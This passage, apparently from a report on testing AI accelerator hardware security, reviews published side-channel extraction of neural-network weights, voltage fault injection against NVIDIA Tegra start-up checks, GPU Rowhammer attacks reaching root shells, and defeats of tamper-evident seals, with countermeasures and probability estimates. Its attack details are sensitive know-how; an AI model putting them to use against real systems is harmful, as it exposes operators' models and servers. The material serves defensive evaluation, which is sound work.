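where *ρ* is the correlation for the right guess and *z* depends on how confident the tester wants to be. The formula assumes that a wrong guess has a true correlation of zero, and gives the number of traces at which the right guess will probably come out ahead despite the noise.

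For 99.99% confidence, *z* is 3.719. If *ρ* is 0.1, the logarithm is 0.2007 and *n* is about 2,750 traces. If *ρ* is 0.05, the logarithm is 0.1001 and *n* is about 11,000. For small correlations the formula is close to 28/*ρ*², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

The 99.99% is the chance that the right guess outranks a single wrong guess. With 255 wrong guesses, the chance that at least one outranks the right guess could be as high as 2.5%. The estimate is too optimistic for weights, because a 16-bit weight can have tens of thousands of plausible values, many of which produce nearly the same predictions as the right one.

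A tester's best guess at a key can also be right by luck. *Success through confidence* shows an attack on the AES cipher in which the best-ranked guess was correct after 280 measurements but wrong after 420, so a report that the attack recovered the key after 280 would have been misleading. It is better to repeat the attack on new measurements and report how often it succeeds.

### Why passing a leakage test is weak evidence

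Recovering a key takes skill and time, so testers often start with a leakage assessment, which only asks whether the measurements depend on the data at all. They record one group of traces with a fixed value and another with random values. At each point in time, they compare the two averages using Welch's *t*-test:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* its number of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a possible leak. Without a leak, a single point would cross either threshold about once in 150,000 tests, but a trace can have several hundred thousand points, so a few may cross by chance.

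In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this test to find where a neural network's weights leaked from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. On one board, 30,000 traces were enough to detect a leak from a weight, but recovering weights took up to 20 million. Detection was easier because the researchers could vary one weight and keep everything else fixed. An attacker can't change the weight and has to distinguish its true value from thousands of others. If a device fails the leakage test, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone could steal the secret.

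A pass is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how many traces the tester collected. A certificate that records a pass without the number of traces is therefore almost meaningless. For example, if the two averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chip passes with 1,000 traces in each group (*t* = 2.2) but fails with 5,000 in each (*t* = 5).

The usual test also compares only averages. Some protected chips have the same average power for both groups but a different spread, or leak only when the tester combines measurements from two points in time. Schneider (2022) extended the theory of the test to cover these higher-order leaks, which usually take many more traces to find.

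Kocher (2015), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, says that testers can show conclusively that a product is insecure, but evidence that it is secure is more open-ended. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues say that judging how well an evaluation captures a product's true security requires asking how close the evaluator's attack was to the best possible one. A leakage test alone isn't enough to determine this.

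In *Practical Security Models for Cryptographic Chip Design*, Schaumont (2025) writes that design models also often leave out glitches, which are subtle electrical effects that can cause leaks. He considers it an open problem to develop a pre-manufacture test that is accurate, complete and fast enough for large chips.

### Extracting neural networks from their emissions

A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict the running total and compare the prediction with the measured power use or electromagnetic signals, much as they would to recover a cryptographic key. The table gives the main published results for NVIDIA hardware.

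| Attack | Device and network | Access and knowledge | Traces | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, an image classifier with 16-bit weights | Opened device, known structure and inputs, an identical board to practise on | Up to 20 million, over 10 days | 9,564 parameters from the first two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, the same classifier with 8-bit weights | The same | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from the first layer |
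| *Kraken*, at close range | Jetson Orin Nano, a two-layer network | Exposed chip, chosen inputs | Typically 100,000–300,000 | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| *Kraken*, at a distance | RTX 4090 graphics card, the language model Llama 3.2 1B | Antenna up to a metre away, behind glass; seven neighbouring weights already known | 2 million | One of three target weights; a short list for the other two |

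In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with BarraCUDA's, attacked the specialised circuits that modern GPUs use for matrix multiplication. These circuits do many multiplications at once, which usually hides any single one in noise. But many of those multiplications use the same weight with different inputs, so the researchers predicted their combined power use. In the best case, combining several moments from each trace reduced the number of traces needed to roughly 10,000. This large improvement in three years came mainly from a better model of the chip.

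The experiment at a distance relied more on what the researchers already knew. They had about 5,100 candidates for each weight, and the correct one ranked first in one case but several places lower in the others. They describe the attack as not yet practical, which seems fair, since an attacker would not normally know the seven neighbouring weights. However, the antenna easily revealed how many tokens (pieces of text) the model generated.

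Other researchers have targeted a network's structure, which an attacker needs before guessing weights. TPUXtract, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), extracts hyperparameters, such as the type and size of each layer, from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator. It does not recover what the network has learned. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which cites TPUXtract, is about adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a network running on a reprogrammable chip. The attack recovered the structure from electromagnetic signals and then estimated the parameters by querying the network, but the estimates changed the network's accuracy.

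### Why weights are harder to recover than keys

The BarraCUDA networks had random weights, and trained networks are harder targets. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the BarraCUDA paper, simulated attacks on trained networks. The first simulations gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of a small eight-layer image classifier exactly.

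Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has a running total of 512. Two candidate weights that give products of 0.31 and 0.32 would both leave the total at 512, so no measurement of the stored total can distinguish them. Attackers don't have this problem with ciphers, which are designed so that a small change in the key causes a large change in the result.

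A classifier also discards information from layer to layer. Many different pictures of cats should end up as "cat", so the values in its deeper layers vary less, and a correlation attack relies on that variation. Qaiss and colleagues found that realistic pictures worked better than random inputs because they kept the values in the deeper layers more varied.

But an attacker may need only an approximate copy. In the same noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces produced a copy of the small classifier that was about as accurate as the original. VGG-11, a larger classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000 traces. The attack on ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, failed even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. A partial copy still had some value, since an attacker could keep the recovered layers and train the rest with less data.

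Noise made extraction much harder. The researchers estimated BarraCUDA's noise by adjusting their simulation until its results were similar to BarraCUDA's. They then attacked a trained network at that noise level, letting errors in early weights carry over to later ones as they would in a real attack. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered exactly 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. Even noise much lower than this estimate would have prevented a full extraction.

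### What this means for data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator. The RTX 4090 is a consumer card, and the Jetsons have far fewer processing units than a chip like the H100. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expect their method to extend to large GPUs, perhaps with several probes recording at once, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues note that such chips run so many calculations in parallel that attackers often see only coarse features, such as a program's memory use.

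Getting close to the chip is also difficult. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the cooling from a powerful consumer card could damage it or make it shut down, which would reveal the attack. The risk is probably greater with a data-centre accelerator. Some attacks avoid physical access by reading power figures through software, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that the figures are detailed enough to extract weights.

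The size of frontier models is a further obstacle. BarraCUDA took about six minutes of analysis for each 16-bit weight. One terabyte holds 500 billion such weights, which would take a single machine 5.7 million years to analyze at that rate. The analysis can run in parallel and will get faster, but Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to large language models. This supports the view RAND reported among its experts that stealing a whole model through a side channel is infeasible.

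Some secrets are much smaller than a full model. Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and an attacker who has the public model needs only those. An attestation key is smaller still. The experiments above targeted weights, so they don't show whether an accelerator's security processor leaks its key while signing. Testing for that leak is probably the better starting point for a red team with limited time.

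### What masking, noise and key rotation do to the cost

The measurement formula can also be used to estimate how much a defence helps. The table starts from a correlation of 0.05. Its figures are rough, and those for masking assume that the attacker's correlation is about the product of the correlations for the separate shares.

| Defence | Correlation | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 11,000 |
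| Twice as much noise | 0.025 | 44,000 |
| Shuffling 16 operations | 0.003 | 2.8 million |
| Masking with two shares | 0.0025 | 4.4 million |
| Masking with three shares | 0.000125 | 1.8 billion |
| New key after 1,000 uses | 0.05 | 11,000, but only 1,000 are available |

Adding noise is simple, but the number of traces an attacker needs rises only with the square of the noise, and generating the noise uses power. Shuffling means doing independent operations in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which one is being measured. Adding up the measurements from all 16 positions reduces the number of traces needed from 2.8 million to about 180,000. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tested a shuffled neural network with 50,000 traces, ten times as many as for the unprotected version, and concluded that the defence worked. This gives a useful lower limit on the traces an attack needs,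 but an attacker with a week could collect far more than 50,000.

Masking splits each secret value into random shares and processes them separately. To protect a secret bit of 1, the chip might store the pair 0 and 1 one time and 1 and 0 the next, choosing at random. Each share on its own is random, so the attacker has to combine measurements of both, which multiplies their noise. Masking therefore works well only if the chip is already noisy. Glitches can also mix the shares by accident. Moradi, Mischke and Paar (2011), in *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware*, measured masking, shuffling and added noise on a real chip and found that attackers needed more traces.

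Masking slows the chip down. The delay hardly matters for an attestation key, which is only used occasionally to sign a short message. Masking every multiplication in a large model would cause a much greater slowdown, and few operators would accept that when the weights are already so hard to extract.

Key rotation limits how many traces an attacker can collect under one key. If the chip replaces its key after 1,000 uses, the attacker needs a correlation of about 0.17 to succeed with the same confidence, over three times the correlation in the table. The new key must be hard to derive from the old one. The chip also needs a long-lived secret to create or certify new keys, and that secret must be protected too.

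Limiting how often a key can sign helps when the key must stay in use for a long time. An operator who keeps requesting attestations can collect 11,000 traces in about 18 minutes at ten signatures a second, but needs more than a week at one a minute. This raises the time score for repeating the attack from 0 points to 6 on ENISA's smartcard scale. Adding two-share masking to the slower rate would increase the time needed to over eight years.

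Shielding can block signals before they reach the attacker. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop their attack at a distance, but it does less against someone who can open the device. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the designers of the IBM 4758 security module put the aluminium shield inside the tamper-sensing membrane, so that an attacker couldn't cut a slot in the shield to let signals out without first getting through the membrane. They also filtered the power supply so that the module's internal activity would not show up on the cable.

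Key rotation does not protect a model's weights, because they stay the same from one query to the next. An operator who runs the model all day can keep recording its power use and electromagnetic signals for as long as he has the machine.

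## What happens when testers induce errors in a chip?

In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error, whereas a side-channel attacker only observes it. A single error at the right moment can make secure boot run an unsigned program, even if its code has no bugs.

### How a disturbance becomes an error

During each tick of a processor's clock, signals travel through its circuits, and at the end of the tick its registers store whatever has arrived. Each tick is long enough for the slowest signal to arrive, provided that the voltage and the clock stay within their limits. Testers can make some signals arrive late by briefly lowering the voltage, which slows the transistors, or by shortening a single tick. An electromagnetic pulse induces stray currents in the wiring, while light releases charge in the silicon and can switch a transistor directly.

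In each case, a register may end up with a wrong value. If it was holding a number, the program continues with the wrong number. If it was holding an instruction, the processor may carry out a different instruction, or one that does nothing, which effectively skips a step.

| Method | What the attacker must reach | How precisely it can be aimed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | The chip's power supply on the board | Poorly, as it affects every circuit on that supply | Large chips have several supplies |
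| Clock | A clock signal from outside the chip | Poorly | Many chips generate their fast clock internally |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The surface of the package | At a region of the chip | Finding a sensitive spot |
| Light | The bare silicon | At a small group of transistors | Opening the package without ruining the chip |

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes voltage faults as the simple option, since lasers and electromagnetic pulses are more accurate but need more sophisticated equipment. Some processors let software adjust their supply voltage, and researchers have used this to cause faults without touching the machine.

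Start-up checks are the usual target because everything that runs later depends on them. Start-up code also runs nearly the same way after every restart, and an attacker who has the board can restart it as often as he likes. Some protections may not be active that early. On the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in Nintendo's Switch console, the start-up code blocked access to itself only when it had finished. Several researchers used voltage faults to skip the blocking step and read the code, and others skipped the signature check.

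Errors can also expose keys. If a chip makes an error while signing an attestation, an attacker may be able to calculate the attestation key from the faulty signature. A carefully designed chip therefore verifies each signature before releasing it.

### The attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the X1 was an exception, so they tested its successor, the Tegra X2. NVIDIA introduced the X2 in 2016 for small devices that need a lot of computing power. Tesla used it in its driver-assistance system, and Mercedes-Benz used it in its car displays.

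The researchers needed physical access to the board and had to modify it to reach the power supply, but they didn't have to open the chip. Their equipment was cheap and easy to get. They spent much of their effort finding something worth attacking, because NVIDIA does not publish the start-up code. Leaked source code from related chips helped them a great deal.

The researchers found a loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. It accepts a program from outside and runs it with the chip's highest privileges, without checking for a signature. Permanent settings disable the loader in finished products. When the researchers induced a voltage fault while the chip was checking those settings, it started the loader anyway. Aedan Cullen's later attack similarly made Raspberry Pi's chip misread its settings. The researchers then used the loader to read out NVIDIA's protected start-up code and the keys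 that decrypt the next stage of its software.

NVIDIA reproduced the experiments and confirmed that the X2 and earlier Tegra chips were susceptible. It said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures, but the researchers did not test this claim.

A firmware update could not easily repair chips already in use, because the vulnerable check is in read-only memory and runs before any firmware that NVIDIA could replace. The X2 allows small corrections to this code through permanent settings, but the weakness is electrical, so a corrected check might also fail under a fault. NVIDIA instead suggested that product makers protect the board with measures such as tough resin, metal shielding that is hard to remove, and extra capacitance inside the board to smooth out disturbances. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants the secrets of just one chip could move it to their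 own board.

They also warn that someone could hide a small device on the board to repeat the fault at every start. The operator of a rented server would have plenty of opportunity to do this.

The X2 is an old chip for small devices, so the attack is weak evidence of how a current data-centre accelerator would respond to it. It is still a good reason for a red team to look for leftover test functions as well as open debug ports.

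### How many attempts does a fault take?

Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, and the attacker has to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 3,000 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At one attempt a second, that takes 50 minutes.

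Suppose the designer adds a second check, so that the attacker needs two faults during the same start-up, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. If the faults are independent, both succeed once in a million attempts on average. A 95% chance of success then takes about 3 million attempts, or 35 days. A second check needs almost no extra resources to run, so it seems well worth adding.

A second check adds much less protection if the faults are not independent. A single disturbance may affect both checks, particularly if they use the same circuit or stored value. If half of the disturbances that defeat the first check also defeat the second, the attacker needs only 6,000 attempts, or 100 minutes.

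The attacker may also be able to tell when he has passed the first check. He could then practise on each check separately until he succeeds, say, one time in ten. He would then pass both checks once in 100 attempts, and 300 attempts would take five minutes.

Attempts also differ in their chance of success. On the Tegra X2, the researchers searched for about eight hours before their first two successes. After that, they could repeat the fault in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two, because they knew where to aim. Nearly all the attempts during the search probably had no chance of working. A laboratory that estimated *p* from those eight hours would have expected the next attack to take thousands of times longer than it did. For this reason, it is useful that ENISA scores finding an attack separately from repeating it.

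The formula can also help interpret a failed test. If 3,000 attempts in a row fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000. But that limit applies only to the kind of disturbance tested, and a better-aimed one might succeed every few seconds.

### Rowhammer: errors from software alone

Rowhammer induces errors without physical access to the board. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The memory regularly refreshes every row, but a program that reads the same rows rapidly enough can flip a bit in a nearby row before the next refresh.

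Researchers described the effect in computers' main memory in 2014. Manufacturers responded with memory chips that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers then learned to hide the reads that cause errors among decoy reads.

A Rowhammer attacker could be a customer, whereas elsewhere the main worry has been the operator of the rented server. The customer might attack another customer who shares the accelerator, or try to take over the operator's machine. Either attack requires only permission to run ordinary programs on the card.

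In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such errors on a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and switched off error correction. They tested four memory banks (large blocks of rows) for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits in total.

Eight flips among billions of bits can do harm because some bits matter far more than others. In a common 16-bit format for weights, five bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One flip of this kind cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the bits that hold a weight's finer digits had almost no effect.

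The attacker had to get the victim's weights into a vulnerable part of memory, and getting them there depended on how the two programs shared the card. The result is good evidence that one error can ruin a model, but weaker evidence that an attacker could cause such an error on any shared card.

### From damaged models to control of the machine

Three attacks published in April 2026 instead targeted page tables, the maps that determine which parts of memory a program may use. If a flipped bit makes an attacker's map point to itself, the attacker can rewrite the map and reach everything in the card's memory.

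From there, the attacker may be able to reach the server's main memory. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is meant to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can access. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default on many machines.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tried to improve on GPUHammer's eight bit flips and obtained about 95 per bank on the A6000. Their attack does not open a root shell (a command line with full control of the machine), whereas GeForge does, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*. That difference may not matter much. Andrew Kwong, one of the researchers, describes read and write access to all of the CPU's memory as a complete compromise in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

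The GeForge attack caused 202 bit flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The attack did not work on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer errors on an A6000 card to exploit ordinary software flaws on the server and obtain a root shell, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU has to let the card write to some of the memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, and the driver did not properly check what it read there.

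GPUBreach also stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from the card's memory. In another experiment, it altered a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of several models to zero. Checking the weights alone would not have revealed the attack, because they had not changed. Attestation might also miss the change if it measured the code before the attacker altered it.

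All these attacks assumed that error correction was off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) does not need it to be off. The attack concentrates more of the memory accesses on the rows next to the target than earlier GPU attacks did. The team tested it on four workstation cards: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, it took over a machine with an A6000 in about a minute, compared with nearly 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

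The table uses the GPUThor team's comparison of error rates. All the vulnerable cards have GDDR6 memory.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000, error correction off | Error correction during the main attack | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Ruined the accuracy of image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Read and write access to the server's memory, with the IOMMU off |
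| GeForge | 18 | Off | Root shell, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Root shell, even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | Root shell, in one case even with the IOMMU on |

### Why error correction seemed sufficient

The A6000's error correction appears to add one byte of check data to each 16-byte block of memory. NVIDIA has not published the method, so the GPUThor team inferred it from experiments. The code can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the card wrongly flips a fourth bit and continues with corrupted data.

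Like a second start-up check, this protection works because the attacker needs two or more faults in the same place. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

*n*² / 2*N*.

A memory bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks. With GDDRHammer's 95 flips per bank, the formula gives one double error in every 1,900 banks. The whole card has only 384 banks, so error correction would almost always have worked. GPUThor produced about 14,300 flips per bank, 150 times as many, which raises the expected number of double errors by a factor of about 23,000, to 12 per bank. The team found between 5 and 26 in the four banks they tested, an average of 13. Random placement therefore seems to explain the double errors fairly well, and error correction lost its safety margin because the attack caused so many more flips.

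The team then repeated the test on the A6000 with error correction switched on. They recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error led to a root shell even with the IOMMU on.

The card shuts down when it detects an error, but programs on it kept running for about a hundredth of a second, long enough to take over the server if the IOMMU was off. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

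An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier job. Lin and colleagues could crash the protected A6000 about once an hour. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as another study found for cloud machines, the card is down about 23% of the time (0.3/1.3). TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives a rate of one reset every two hours, but the paper's figure is more reliable.

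### Which accelerators resist Rowhammer?

None of these teams produced errors on a data-centre accelerator with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type stacked beside the processor in chips like the H100. The GPUHammer team found no bit flips on an A100. The GPUThor team found none on an A30, which also uses HBM, or on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 or several workstation cards of the later Ada generation.

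This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the cards are immune. The GPUThor team tested only one gigabyte on each of them, with methods developed for other cards. These cards might have different built-in defences that stop those methods but not new ones. Researchers using special test equipment have already produced Rowhammer errors in an older generation of HBM. Lin and colleagues report in GPUBreach that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell.

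Newer memory also corrects errors inside the memory chip, which can hide single bit flips from testers. If testers see no errors, there may have been no flips, or the chip may have corrected them all. If the chip corrected them, a stronger attack could still cause a serious problem, as GPUThor showed on the A6000.

Confidential computing removes the threat of one customer attacking another's data in an accelerator's memory, because the accelerator serves only one customer at a time. It is still unknown whether an attack on page tables would work in that mode.

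### Which countermeasures would help?

Bittner and colleagues recommend combining detectors with more robust software to defend against physical faults, since neither can rule out a successful attack. NVIDIA has patented a detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage on another. A detector can miss an unusually shaped disturbance, and one that monitors only voltage may not detect a laser.

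A chip's response to an alarm can matter more than the detector's sensitivity. Suppose the earlier attack, which succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, faces a detector that detects nine in ten attempts, whether or not they would have worked.

| Response to an alarm | The attacker's prospects |
|---|---|
| Restart | 95% chance of success after about eight hours |
| Lock for one minute | 95% chance of success after about 19 days |
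| Erase the keys | About one chance in 9,000 of success before the keys are gone |

Erasing the keys is by far the strongest response, but an ordinary power disturbance could then wipe the keys of a working accelerator. Locking the chip is a reasonable compromise if it keeps a record of the alarm when the power goes off, since otherwise an attacker can clear the lock by unplugging it.

In software, designers can repeat important checks after a random delay, so that the attacker doesn't know when to cause the second fault. They can also store a decision as several bits instead of one. If "locked" is 0 and "unlocked" is 1, flipping one bit is enough to change one to the other. If the two are eight-bit patterns that differ in every position, the attacker has to flip all eight bits, and the chip can treat any other pattern as an attack. Designers can also use a counter to check that the program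 has gone through every step in order.

The X2 did not contain most of these measures, but the leaked code for a later version of the Tegra X1 did, so NVIDIA evidently knew about them. A tester should look for them in the compiled program as well as the source code, because the compiler may remove a repeated check as unnecessary.

In 2025, NVIDIA advised switching on error correction to protect against Rowhammer. The GPUHammer team found that on the A6000 this slowed AI work by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. GPUThor has shown that error correction is not enough on its own, though it still makes an attack much slower. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice in August 2026. TechRadar found no patch when it reported the attack.

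Stronger defences would mostly have to come from the makers of memory and accelerators. Memory chips could count how often each row is read and refresh its neighbours before errors occur. Accelerators could add a cryptographic check to page tables, so that a changed entry would no longer work. NVIDIA could also make some changes in software, such as keeping page tables away from customers' data and having the driver check everything it receives from the card. Checking the driver's input would block GPUBreach's route into the server but would not prevent the memory errors.

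Operators can keep the IOMMU on, avoid sharing vulnerable cards between customers, and look for sudden increases in corrected errors. But the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an error the card repairs wrongly looks like a successful correction.

A red team should also test the card with the settings that customers get. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable cards with error correction off by default. The company that supplied three of GPUThor's four cards gave customers no way to turn error correction on.

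## How are seals, enclosures and chip packages tested?

An attacker usually has to open a server's case to fit an interposer or disturb the power supply, and seals and enclosures guard against this. Testers check whether an intruder can get in without leaving a trace or, if the device is meant to erase its keys when opened, whether the intruder can reach the keys before they are erased.

### Three ways to detect an intruder

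A conventional seal must preserve evidence that it was opened until an inspector checks it. A tamper-responsive mesh is a fine conducting track that covers the electronics on all sides. A circuit continuously measures the track's electrical properties and erases the keys if they change.

In a third type of enclosure, the key comes from the physical structure of the mesh. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how this could work for accelerators. No two meshes leave the factory exactly alike, so a device can measure its own mesh and compute a secret key from the result. Such a mesh is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Drilling through it changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key it needs to sign attestations or decrypt its data.

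| | Tamper-evident seal | Tamper-responsive mesh | Enclosure that supplies the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Opening of the lid or door it is attached to | Damage anywhere the mesh covers, as it happens | Damage to the structure, when the device next computes the key |
| Power | None, or a battery for electronic seals | Constant, so it needs a battery for transport and power cuts | None while the device is off |
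| What an inspector must do | Examine each seal, check its number and know the signs of tampering | Check that the device still has its keys, and see that the battery is replaced in time | Ask the device for a signature, which can be done remotely |
| Main weakness | An intruder can hide or repair the damage, or fit a counterfeit | False alarms, and attacks that avoid the sensors | Slow reaction to an attack on a running device |
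| Public record of attacks | Testers have defeated hundreds of designs | Testers have defeated some older types | For accelerators, only a proposal |

A PUF may take seconds to compute its key, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors that react within milliseconds, but those need power, so the enclosure would lose its main advantage. Once computed, the key also passes through ordinary wires and registers, so the designer has to place these where nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF.

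### How 244 seals fared

The most extensive results on seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, which worked at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing. Tearing a seal off didn't count, because an inspector would see that it was missing.

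*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports on 244 seal designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Johnston's team defeated all of them with tools and materials that almost anyone could get. The table covers the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
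| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Extra cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Most of these attacks would score very low on an attack-potential scale. Price was a poor guide to security, since each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) adds that 19% of the designs played a role in nuclear safeguards.

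The times assume a well-practised attacker and exclude the practice itself, which often took much longer than devising the attack. The evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is also uneven. The team developed 393 attacks. For 7%, it ran blind or double-blind tests with the seal's real users or inspectors, and for another 7% it ran less formal tests. For 52%, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience because it had no users to test against. The study is strong evidence that people can open and reclose seals quickly, but weaker evidence of how often a real inspector would miss the tampering. It is also 20 years old, so anyone buying a seal today should have that seal tested.

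Whether a defeat is detected also depends on how closely the inspector looks. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sort defeats into four types. Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure, and type 2 fools one who examines the outside of the seal unusually carefully. Type 3 also survives an examination of the seal's interior, and type 4 survives the best forensic methods. When the paper was written, the team had demonstrated 289 defeats on 198 designs and classed about 15% of the defeats as type 4. The team could not think of any method that would reveal these, but accepted that one might exist.

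A good test of a seal needs dozens or even hundreds of samples, some of which the testers destroy. Johnston and Garcia report that clients often gave them a single seal and wanted it back undamaged. A real attacker could easily get more, since most manufacturers give samples away.

Testers also need to examine how people buy, store, fit, check and throw away the seals. If a customer seals a rented server but leaves the spare seals in the operator's office, the operator can open the server and fit a new seal, and the customer will notice only if they recorded the old seal's number. A laboratory that tested the seal alone would miss this problem. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, also advises clients to reject any assessment that finds no vulnerabilities, which seems sensible for seals given this record.

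### Does training help inspectors?

Johnston reports that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people fit and inspect the seal. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. These countermeasures help little if the inspector doesn't know what to look for. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) says that inspectors need substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and a lot of practice, and that many organisations will not pay for this.

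General expertise doesn't seem to be enough. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describes a test at a conference in which 72 tamper-detection experts tried to pick out food and drug packages that a student had opened and reclosed. They did no better than if they had guessed. (Johnston and Warner give the number of experts as 71.)

In another experiment, the Los Alamos team made counterfeits of clay seal impressions like those used in the ancient world. Volunteers with no instruction misjudged nearly a third of the impressions. They also called too many genuine ones fake, although they knew that fakes were rare. The counterfeits were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals because the casts shrank as they dried. Anyone who knew this and had an original for comparison could have spotted them reliably.

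This suggests that inspectors benefit most from knowing the particular attack and having a genuine seal on hand. However, neither experiment compared the same kind of inspector with and without training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Some designers have tried to make inspection easier. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, by Smartt, Benin and colleagues, describes a material under development at Sandia National Laboratories that "bleeds" colour where something penetrates it. The stain is permanent, so an inspector would only have to look for it.

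The Los Alamos team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that is erased when someone opens the container. To conceal the entry, an intruder would have to restore a secret he never knew, rather than hide damage. One prototype displays the time with a matching two-letter code, and erases its key when opened. Each letter is one of 13, so an intruder who resets the seal has one chance in 169 of guessing the code for a later time.

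Some of these seals are mechanical. The electronic ones need batteries, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell a failed battery from tampering. The claim that anti-evidence seals are more secure comes from their inventors, who had earlier found that manufacturers overrate their own seals. Outsiders should therefore attack the prototypes before anyone relies on them.

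### How many devices should an inspector check?

Checking every seal in a large data centre would take a long time, so inspectors may check a random sample. Let *f* be the fraction of devices that someone has altered, *d* the chance that the inspector recognises an altered device when he examines it, and *n* the number he checks. The chance that he finds at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

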